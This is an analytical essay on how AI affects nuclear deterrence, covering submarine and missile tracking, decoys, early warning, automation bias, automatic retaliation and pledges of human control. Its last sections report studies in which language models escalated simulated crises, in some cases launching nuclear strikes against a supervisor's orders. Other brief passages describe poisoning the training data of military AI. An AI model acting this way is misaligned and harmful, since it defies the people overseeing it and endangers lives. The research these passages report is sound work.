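Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly rely on sound to find submarines. Passive sonar listens for the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller, while active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. A steel hull also disturbs the earth's magnetic field slightly, and radar satellites might be able to detect a faint wake on the surface. The most plausible way AI could make submarines vulnerable is by combining all this data, perhaps with readings from thousands of underwater drones, to track each submarine continuously.

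The physical limits seem much more severe at sea than on land. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, argues that no algorithm can fully make up for a quieter submarine or a noisier ocean, because a system sensitive enough to detect faint sounds also picks up many things that aren't submarines. Suppose a network checks a million patches of ocean every hour and wrongly reports a submarine in one in every 10,000. It would produce 100 false contacts an hour, along with perhaps ten real ones. Better algorithms could reduce the false contacts, but Stefanick finds that the range of passive sonar appears to be shrinking anyway, and nuclear submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide.

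In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. He found that only AI applied to passive sonar improved detection, and only incrementally. He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to materialise in the coming decades. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) is much more pessimistic, warning that by the 2050s navies may be unable to counter new ways of detecting their submarines. Forecasts that far ahead are very uncertain, but navies can't ignore them, because submarines that enter service in the 2030s may still be on patrol in the 2050s.

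Cote (2019) points out that the answer also depends on whose submarines are being hunted, by whom and where. The Belfer Center brief says that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. Those submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. American submarines can sail straight into tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean. In the published exchange *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for thinking American missile submarines were under threat. The objection seems fair, but it doesn't show that Russian and Chinese submarines are equally safe.

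Russia and China keep many of their missile submarines in "bastions", areas near their own coasts that ships, aircraft and mines can protect. Clark and Walton, in work for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, report that both countries have fitted these waters with networks of sensors. Stefanick expects new technology to help the defenders more than the hunters, because sensors are easier to install and maintain near home than in a distant ocean. The US Navy also has fewer attack submarines for this kind of hunt, with 50 in 2022 compared with 96 in 1985.

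### Decoys and deception

A defender can do a lot to make its weapons harder to find. MacDonald argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that simple changes in how crews operate can easily keep mobile missiles survivable today. Crews can move in short bursts, at night or under cloud, and hide in tunnels or beneath netting. Driving faster also helps, because a launcher travelling at 70 km/h instead of 50 could be anywhere in almost twice the area. In a war the defender could also jam or destroy satellites, though this would be much more provocative. At sea, a navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker as a decoy.

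Decoys can greatly increase the number of warheads an attack requires. If a defender with 100 launchers adds 300 dummy trucks that the attacker can't tell from the real ones, an attacker using three warheads per target needs 1,200 warheads instead of 300. But software that combines many kinds of data might notice a truck with no guards or radio traffic, so the defender might have to fake the whole convoy. Even that would probably cost less than the satellites and warheads needed to defeat it.

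The defender can also try to mislead the software. Geist and Lohn describe how a system's adversary could tamper with its training data, either by hacking or by deliberately setting false precedents. For instance, a missile force could send the same kind of fuel truck out with its launchers in every exercise, then leave the trucks behind in a crisis. An adversary can also make small changes to an image that cause a trained system to misclassify it.

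Geist and Lohn drew on workshops that RAND held in 2017. One group, made up mostly of nuclear-security experts, thought AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. Another, which included a prominent AI expert, disagreed because it thought most machine learning was inherently easy to fool. AI has improved enormously since then, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites extensive evidence that clever adversaries can still manipulate the most advanced systems.

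Edward Geist took the argument further in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, arguing that AI may create more uncertainty in war than it removes, since it can help one side deceive as well as help the other see. For example, a defender might use AI to generate realistic radio traffic for convoys that don't exist. The deception doesn't have to work every time, because the attacker has to find nearly all of the defender's missiles.

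Measures that hide nuclear forces deter an attacker only if the attacker knows about them. A government that has secretly corrupted its rival's training data can't announce this without losing the advantage, and the rival may attack in the mistaken belief that it has found all of the government's nuclear forces. More launchers, or decoys that everyone knows exist, are safer in this respect.

Countermeasures also take time. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could change the balance, and Lalwani accepts that very fast progress might do so. If progress is slower, the defender seems to have the advantage, particularly at sea, because many of its countermeasures are cheap and don't require AI as good as the attacker's.

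### How fear changes a rival's behaviour

A government may act as if its nuclear forces were vulnerable even when they aren't. Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system is destabilising if rivals think it works, whether or not it does, and that one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, also treats beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, as an influence on the risks countries will take in bringing AI into their nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a state quick to launch in a crisis.

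One response is to build more weapons. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, doubling the force from 100 to 200 launchers would raise the average number of survivors from five to ten. It would also cut the chance that none survives from 0.6 per cent to about 0.004 per cent. However, building more weapons is slow and expensive, and rivals may respond by doing the same.

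Launch on warning, or firing missiles before the enemy's warheads arrive, is quicker to adopt. It makes a disarming strike much less useful because the attacker might hit empty launchers, but it also means a false alarm could start a war. A government could also move its launchers out of their garrisons early in a crisis, although a rival might mistake this for preparation to attack. States with small arsenals have the most to fear. Defense Priorities, an American think tank, describes an argument that they have reason to "go early and go massively" before they lose their weapons.

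The clearest evidence of such a reaction comes from Russia. Around 2000, it planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It later invested in the Sarmat, a large new missile whose silos would probably not survive a first strike without a defence system. Geist and Lohn infer that Russian leaders had become less confident in their mobile missiles and were moving towards launching during an attack rather than after it. They also see Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo, Status-6 (now called Poseidon), as a way to guarantee retaliation. The torpedo would cross the ocean beyond the reach of missile defences and would need AI to steer itself.

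China has expanded its arsenal quickly. *US strategy and force posture for an era of nuclear tripolarity* (Lieber and Press, 2023) expected it to grow from about 350 deliverable warheads to 700 within a few years, and the Pentagon projected at least 1,500 by 2035. The Pentagon also reported in 2021 that China was building hundreds of new silos and intended to move to launch on warning. Chinese experts had worried about their mobile missiles long before this expansion. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) concluded that the DF-31's survival was not guaranteed because the American arsenal was so large, though Li doubted that a proposed American radar system could track the missile persistently.

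None of this shows how much AI influenced either country's decisions. Missile defence and accurate conventional weapons would give Russia and China reason to do the same things, and China may also want a larger arsenal for status or leverage. However, Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018 that both governments appeared to believe the United States was trying to use AI to threaten their nuclear forces.

American intentions may not matter much to Russia and China. The United States wants to be able to find the launchers of a minor nuclear power, but both countries fear that the same technology could eventually threaten their own. Lieber and Press argued in 2017 that the United States would improve its sensors and precision weapons for ordinary wars regardless, so holding back on counterforce would gain it little. They recommended stronger counterforce capabilities and no cuts to the American arsenal,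 though they conceded in their brief that this could trigger arms races.

A conventional war could also threaten nuclear forces without anyone intending it to. If American submarines entered a bastion to sink Chinese attack submarines, officers in Beijing might think the Americans were hunting the missile submarines. Stefanick quotes a recommendation that the United States consider limiting such operations, even if that meant giving up some of its conventional advantage.

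Geist and Lohn suggest agreements not to base weapons suited to a disarming strike within a certain distance of mobile launchers. Governments could check compliance more easily than they could check software, at least for weapons on land or surface ships, but it would be hard to verify that submarines were keeping their distance. Greater distance would help even if tracking were perfect, because launchers could move while a weapon was on its way. A launcher driving at 50 km/h could be anywhere in an area of about 1,960 square kilometres after a 30-minute flight, nine times the area for a ten-minute flight. The advantage would be smaller against weapons that can receive new coordinates in flight.

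## AI in nuclear warning and command

A government that fears a first strike may plan to launch its missiles on warning. Much then depends on whether the warning is right and whether anyone has time to question it. AI might make warnings more accurate, but it could also make people less likely to question them.

### From sensor to decision

The nuclear warning and command chain usually starts with satellites that detect the heat of a missile's exhaust. Ground radars can confirm the launch some minutes later. Computers estimate where the missile will land, officers judge whether the attack is real, and advisers present options to the national leader. If the leader decides to launch, a communications network carries the order to the crews. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less, so the leader may have only a few minutes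 to decide.

American officials mainly want AI in the early part of the nuclear warning and command chain. According to War on the Rocks' *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said AI could automate data collection and help process data and share it with allies faster. Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI has to be used throughout nuclear command and control and will hugely benefit early warning, but that the president must decide whether to use the weapons.

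The Pentagon's adoption of AI in nuclear operations seems slow so far. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told War on the Rocks in 2026 that nuclear operations were clearly a lower priority for AI at the Pentagon than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Their one example of progress was cybersecurity for the nuclear command network. AI tools from conventional operations could still influence nuclear decisions, though, because the Pentagon plans to connect conventional and nuclear command.

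Outsiders know much less about Russia and China. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official, told ChinaTalk that each country's military use of AI is "obviously a well-kept secret". *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that both countries, like the United States, are experimenting with decision-support systems in their command structures, though not necessarily in nuclear command. Russia inherited Perimeter, a partly automatic Soviet system for ordering retaliation, but it is unclear whether Russia has added AI to it. If China moves to launch on warning, as the Pentagon expects, its warning software will matter much more.

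### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, indicated that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Protocol required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack. He judged the alarm false because he expected a real American first strike to involve hundreds or thousands of missiles. Oko had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches, according to Arab News.

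Arab News credits Petrov with preventing a nuclear strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) claims only that a report from him could have led Soviet leaders to retaliate. This is easier to defend, since the leaders might have waited for radar to confirm the launches. Petrov himself thought nobody above him would have questioned his report.

The episode is good evidence that a warning system can fail in a way its designers didn't foresee, and that a person can catch the error using knowledge the machine lacks. It is weaker evidence about modern AI. A system trained on enough satellite images might learn to recognise reflected sunlight, though it could still misread something else that was missing from its training data.

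Petrov's case does not show that people are generally better judges than machines. He said the authorities were lucky that he was on shift that night. His reasoning could also have misled him, since an enemy might fire a few missiles at the leadership before a larger attack. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

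Some accidents have also involved people trusting a machine too much. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two from 2003, when failures in the Patriot missile's automatic tracking and identification helped cause three deaths. Part of the problem was that its operators relied on the automatic settings by default.

### How much an alarm proves

A hypothetical warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, the system would give about one real alarm and 100 false ones over a million such days. The probability that an alarm signalled a real attack would therefore be only about 1 per cent.

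In a grave crisis, the chance of an attack on a given day might be one in 100. Over 10,000 such days, the same machine would raise 99 real alarms and about one false one, so the probability that an alarm meant an attack would be about 99 per cent.

| Kind of day | Chance of an attack | Chance of a false alarm | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
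| Ordinary, with a better system | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| Tense | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| Grave crisis | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 99% |
| Grave crisis with confusing signals | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 50% |

The 99 per cent figure is less reassuring than it looks. In a crisis both sides move their forces and may jam each other's sensors, so false alarms could become much more common, as in the last row. Officials may also mistake a tense day for a grave crisis, and they would then be 99 per cent sure of an attack when the true probability is 50 per cent.

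The same arithmetic applies to Petrov's reasoning. Relations were bad in 1983, so suppose the alarm alone made an attack 50 per cent likely. If only one real attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, but half of all false alarms would show that few, the probability falls to about 2 per cent.

A second sensor can help even more. If a radar has the same error rates as the satellites and its errors are unrelated to theirs, the probability of an attack when both raise an alarm is 99 per cent, even on an ordinary day. But if one in ten of the satellites' false alarms also appears on the radar, perhaps because one program interprets data from both, that probability drops to about 9 per cent. Combining data from many sensors is one of the most attractive uses of AI in early warning, but it could also cause this kind of shared error.

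### Scarce data and deliberate deception

Nobody can easily check whether a warning system gives a false alarm only once in 10,000 days. After 1,000 days without one, its engineers could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate was below about one in 330 days. To support the one-in-10,000 claim, they would need about 30,000 days without a false alarm, or 82 years. They could replay old recordings to save time, but rivals keep introducing missiles that the recordings don't include.

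The claim that the system detects 99 per cent of attacks is even harder to check because, without real attacks, engineers have to rely on missile tests and simulations. In a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani warn that a system that performs well in simulations may struggle in real operations.

Poor data can also distort a government's estimate of how likely an attack is before any alarm sounds. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that officials fed it selected data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression. Its biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer. A government that already feared an attack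 would also be more likely to believe a false alarm.

An adversary could also tamper with a warning system. Mennesson and Harjani point out that corrupted training data could make a system ignore particular threats, possibly without anyone noticing until a crisis. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a hacker might try to start a war between two enemies by faking an attack. Accidental false alarms come at random, mostly on ordinary days when officers have good reason to doubt them, but a hacker can wait for a crisis, when officers are more likely to believe an attack is under way.

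Keeping a network off the internet makes a cyberattack harder, but American and Israeli hackers still sabotaged Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz. In war games that Schwartz and Horowitz cite, many players who could exploit a flaw in their opponent's nuclear command network did so. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this opportunity launched a nuclear attack.

### Whether people question the machine

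Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at each picture. These pictures hid some or all of the aircraft's identifying features.

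In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also varied at random whether the advice was correct.

People changed about 23 per cent of their answers. They followed the well-tested human adviser most often, but when the adviser was still being tested, they followed the algorithm more often than the person. A little knowledge of AI may make people rely on it more. In the researchers' statistical model, people with the least background in AI changed their answer 20 per cent of the time after advice from an algorithm, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most.

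But changing an answer wasn't always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The main results are therefore a better measure of how much people relied on the algorithm than of how often they relied on it too much. Identifying aircraft in an online survey is also much less stressful than deciding whether a nuclear war has begun.

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets were less prone to automation bias and trusted the algorithm more appropriately. Their training may explain this, but the researchers say they can't prove it. The cadets were volunteers, and fewer than half of those invited took part.

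More accurate warning systems may make automation bias worse, because an officer whose system has been right for 20 years has had little practice in doubting it. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a system that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

### The case for better warning

AI could make nuclear war less likely. If it reduced false alarms, leaders would have fewer occasions to launch by mistake, and adversaries would be less tempted to attack by surprise if it missed fewer real attacks. Software could also sort through far more sensor data than officers can under pressure. If it cut the time needed to assess an alarm from ten minutes to two, the leader would have eight more minutes to decide how to respond. Governments can also use AI to find flaws in their own command networks before an enemy does.

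The main objection is that governments may not use these gains to be more cautious. A leader could use the extra eight minutes to wait for another radar report, but military planners could use them to fire sooner. Schelling found that better warning equipment can lead both sides to tolerate more false alarms. Speed can also make errors harder to stop, and a nuclear strike cannot be undone. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about a trillion dollars off American shares within minutes, though the market recovered.

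These objections apply much less to AI that helps people check an alarm than to AI that produces one. A program that looked for innocent explanations, such as reflected sunlight or a scheduled space launch, would give officers reasons to wait. If it mistook a real attack for one of these, a government with enough submarines at sea could still retaliate, but a government without a secure second-strike force would have more to fear from the mistake.

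### Automatic retaliation

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. Once officers switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and found no working communications link to the leadership, it transferred launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to decide whether to launch.

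Such a system could make leaders less hasty, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow even if he dies has less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. Perimeter responded to explosions, so reflected sunlight could not have triggered it. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States might need an automated system of its own, because new weapons such as stealthy cruise missiles leave less time to respond.

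The obvious danger is that an accidental explosion combined with a communications failure could be mistaken for an attack that had killed the government. The officer in the bunker might be able to tell the difference, but he would be cut off from the people best placed to help him. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret during the Cold War, so the system could reassure the few Soviet officials who knew about it but couldn't deter Americans who had never heard of it. The United States has less need for such a system, since its submarines could retaliate after an attack.

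A government could also announce an automated system to make a threat more believable. Schelling's box with the roulette wheel inside worked on this principle. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version he only hints at a nuclear response. In another he promises to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignores the warning, and in a third he says AI will launch it automatically.

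In a study of 800 members of the British public, those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher, and the risk of accidental nuclear use about 13 points higher, than those who read that Putin would decide. In a second study of about 1,060 people, which used milder wording, automation again made the threat more credible but had no statistically significant effect on support for crossing the red line.

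The third study, of 117 British Members of Parliament, is the most relevant to what a government would do. The MPs thought nuclear use about equally likely with the automated threat (39.1 per cent) and the explicit human one (38.5 per cent). But they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have had a better excuse for backing down.

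This is modest evidence that automation can strengthen a threat, and it isn't very reassuring even if it's right. The threat in the scenario protected an invasion, so the same technique could help an aggressor. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove that to its enemies, who might suspect Putin could switch it off. If they guessed wrong, a single NATO missile could start a nuclear war that neither side wanted. Schwartz and Horowitz say their findings don't mean states should adopt such systems.

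### Promises of human control

The United States made the first official promise in 2022. Vaddi recounted on ChinaTalk that the Biden administration pledged in its Nuclear Posture Review to keep a "human in the loop" for every step critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. McGuire recalls suggesting such a promise in 2021, when defence officials thought it strange that anyone would let AI make the decision. Britain and France adopted versions of the pledge, and all three countries submitted a joint document during the 2022 review of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

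On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". BusinessLIVE (2024) reported that the official Chinese summary of the meeting echoed this point, but that it was unclear whether further talks would follow. The statement is narrower than the American, British and French wording, which also covers actions critical to "informing" the decision and so seems to include early warning. Vaddi wouldn't call the statement an agreement, though he thinks it shows that both countries have the same intention.

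The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, on 1 December 2025. The resolution, which isn't binding, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications, including any AI in them. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves.

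The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

Three of the opponents had already promised human control, so their votes don't mean they want machines to launch missiles. Mennesson and Harjani report that Britain, France and the United States objected because the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command, and that China abstained for a similar reason. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first. The American vote also fitted a wider dislike of international rules on AI, according to the Arms Control Association's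 *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. On another resolution about military AI, the American delegation had warned against "creating a global governance regime".

China, Russia and the United States had a chance to discuss AI in nuclear warning and command in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The full text of their declaration, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI. Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials, and nuclear weapons. On nuclear weapons, Xi, Putin and Trump reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

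The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* reported Trump as saying that he and Xi had discussed AI that day and agreed that guardrails were good. Treasury Secretary Bessent made his much broader claim about human involvement in military operations the next day. Nothing in the declaration supports that claim, and the promised nuclear dialogue has no timetable. Schwartz and Horowitz's list of countries that have promised human control over nuclear use includes China, France, Britain and the United States but not Russia, which made no such promise in the declaration.

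The nuclear dialogue could still make false alarms less dangerous without addressing AI. ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that China, Russia and the United States agree to notify each other before launching certain missiles and space rockets. Russia already has such agreements with the other two, but China and the United States have none with each other. An officer who knows when and where a test is due has good reason to doubt an alarm that matches it.

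War on the Rocks points out that there is no simple way to verify promises of human control. This matters least for the narrowest promise, because few leaders would want to hand the decision to a machine anyway. The broader promises could change how governments build and use warning systems, but rivals would find it much harder to check compliance.

### Errors that reach the decision-maker

Keeping a person in charge of the final decision doesn't remove mistakes made before it. A president facing an alarm probably wouldn't study the raw satellite data. He would hear how many missiles were coming and how sure his officers were. If software had already discarded some signals and combined the rest into one estimate, he couldn't tell whether it had made an error. To correct one, he would need information that hadn't passed through the same software, or time for somebody to find it. Petrov could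 see that the system was reporting only five missiles, but an officer who saw only "97 per cent probability of attack" would have had much less information for judging whether the alarm was false.

Automation bias can also cancel out an improvement in the warning system. Suppose an old system gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and its officers recognise 90 per cent of its false alarms. One gets past them every 100,000 days on average. A new system gives a tenth as many false alarms, but the officers trust it so much that they recognise only 10 per cent. One then gets past them about every 111,000 days, only slightly less often than with the old system.

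Cotton has called for research into the "cascading effects of AI models" and the indirect use of AI in nuclear decision-making. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* goes further and proposes that governments set a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch for the whole chain, including its software and its people. The proposal is based on the regulation of nuclear power stations, where engineers map the sequences of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each. By 1986 American regulators had set a benchmark of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of reactor operation.

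That benchmark would be very demanding for nuclear launches. If a false alarm occurred on one day in 10,000, keeping the risk below one in a million per year would mean that no more than about one alarm in 36,500 could lead to a launch. No exercise could show that officers and leaders were that reliable. Nuclear command systems also have to allow for an enemy trying to make several safeguards fail at once, which reactor engineers usually don't.

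Governments could still use the method to find the weakest part of the chain. For example, they could give officers false alarms in exercises, with and without an AI system's assessment, and count how many of the alarms the officers question.

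## Whether machines escalate crises that people would contain

Most clashes between nuclear powers would begin well below the nuclear level, with ships, aircraft or drones. Leaders have usually managed to contain such clashes, partly because they had hours or days to think. Autonomous weapons could take that time away by reacting to each other before anyone can intervene. Staff officers may also ask language models for advice in a crisis, and the advice may be too aggressive.

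### Weapons that react to each other

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon used software to price copies of a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's. Neither rule was foolish by itself, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent a day, and the book reached more than $23 million before anybody stepped in.

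Violence between autonomous weapons could grow in the same way. Suppose each side's software responds to an attack with a fixed percentage of the force it just faced. If one side returns 130 per cent and the other 70 per cent, each full exchange multiplies the force by 0.91 (1.3 × 0.7), and the fighting dies down. If the second side returns 90 per cent, the multiplier is 1.17 and the fighting grows, even though only one side responds with more force than it faced. With a full exchange every ten seconds, the force would grow tenfold in about two and a half minutes.

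Neither side could test whether its autonomous weapons would escalate a crisis that people would contain, because it would need the other side's software. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) raised this problem and imagined two swarms of such weapons monitoring each other at close range in a crisis. Whichever fired second might lose everything, so both would have to react almost at once, and a glint of sunlight misidentified as a rocket flame could start the shooting.

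The usual precedent is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a brief collapse in share prices. An automated program began selling many futures contracts in a nervous American market. High-frequency trading programs bought them and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange helped end the fall by pausing trading in the contracts for five seconds.

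In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) uses the 2010 stock market flash crash to explain a "flash war". An exchange can halt all its traders at once, and regulators cancelled some of the most absurd trades after the crash. No comparable authority can halt two opposing armies, and the sinking of a ship cannot be reversed.

The analogy with trading software fits cyberattacks better than drones, because programs can attack and respond in milliseconds and never run out of ammunition. A drone has to fly to its target and carries few munitions, so a fight between swarms would soon run short of weapons. A commander can also limit what a swarm may do without fresh orders, for example by letting it shoot at drones that attack it but not at ships or bases. This works a little like the exchange's pause, and one side can adopt it alone, though it may lose some drones.

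### A wargame and some lost drones

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame that tested how people would handle autonomous weapons in a future Asian crisis involving the United States, China, Japan and the two Koreas. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces, and some used that choice to show resolve, much as a government might put bombers on alert. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation that nobody had intended. Wong and colleagues also concluded that uncrewed forces might deter less well than crewed ones, since a rival could see replacing soldiers with machines as a sign of weaker commitment.

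A single game can show how such an escalation might happen, but not how often it would. The designers also had to assume how the weapons would behave, because no army had enough of them to use as a model.

Erik Lin-Greenberg's experiments suggest instead that using drones can limit escalation. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), he gave groups of security professionals the same crisis, except that some lost a crewed aircraft to enemy fire and others lost a drone. The groups that lost a drone retaliated less. Something similar happened in June 2019, after Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved strikes but called them off, saying that killing about 150 people would be a disproportionate response to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

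Both findings can be true. Lin-Greenberg's players chose their own responses, and losing a drone gave them less to avenge. In the RAND game, machines sometimes responded before the players could consider how little they had lost. A government that wants the calming effect of drones therefore has to let people decide whether to retaliate.

Drones may still make crises more common, because a government will send one where it would not risk a pilot, and its rival will be quicker to shoot it down. Suppose crewed flights lead to one shootdown a year, with a 20 per cent chance of serious escalation, while drone flights lead to five, each with a 5 per cent chance. The yearly risk of serious escalation with drones is about 23 per cent, slightly higher than with crewed aircraft, even though each shootdown is much less likely to escalate.

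### The first experiments with language models

In 2024 researchers began publishing studies that put language models in charge of simulated states. Those models are long out of date, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each simulation, copies of one model ran eight invented countries, while another model described the consequences of their decisions. Some simulations began peacefully, and others began with an invasion or a cyberattack. Fujimoto and Benz recount that all five models showed a statistically significant initial escalation, which was sometimes sudden. Peaceful actions were more common than violent ones, but most of the models showed violent or nuclear escalation in rare cases.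 A version of GPT-4 without the later training that makes chatbots more cautious wrote "We have it! Let's use it" to justify a nuclear attack.

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national-security experts play a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams for *Human vs. Machine*, then gave OpenAI models such as GPT-4 the same crisis. The models and the experts agreed on many broad choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them strongly. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, so such a model might have given a staff officer much the same answer when asked to imitate a cautious enemy as when asked to imitate a reckless one.

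Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and o1, for *Nuclear Deployed*. Some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not make them safer. However, the researchers designed the scenarios to make a model's goals conflict. The study is good evidence that models could behave this way, but it gives little idea of how often an ordinary military user would have encountered such behaviour.

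### Payne's nuclear crisis game

In the best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, modelled loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha had better technology and 1,944 warheads, while State Beta had a much larger army and 347 warheads. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

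On every turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from that intention. Both sides moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's action before choosing its own.

The models chose from 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The program gave each action a number from −95 to 1,000, but the models received only written descriptions. The side with the higher number then gained territory, generally more when the gap was bigger. A side won outright if it led by five points. Otherwise, the side ahead when time ran out won.

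Payne also added accidents. When a side took any nuclear action, even a threat, the program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident learned that it was one. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games.

The table shows how often each model reached each level in its 14 appearances. A game against its own copy counts as two.

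| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| "Tactical use" or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Full strategic attack | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Full strategic attacks happened only three times. Gemini chose one deliberately. The other two were accidents in which GPT-5.2 had instead chosen a final warning in one case and several tactical strikes in the other.

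GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when it had a deadline. Without one, it reached the "tactical use" level in one of six appearances and lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight appearances and won six of its eight games. On the last turn of a game it was losing, GPT-5.2 wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat" before launching a nuclear strike.

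If the appearances were independent, chance would produce a split as lopsided as one in six against eight in eight only about 0.3 per cent of the time. The bigger problem is that the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without. In one, the prompt warned of an imminent nuclear attack and called for "decisive nuclear action". In another, it threatened the destruction of the regime and advised that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the stories. Running each story with and without a deadline would separate them.

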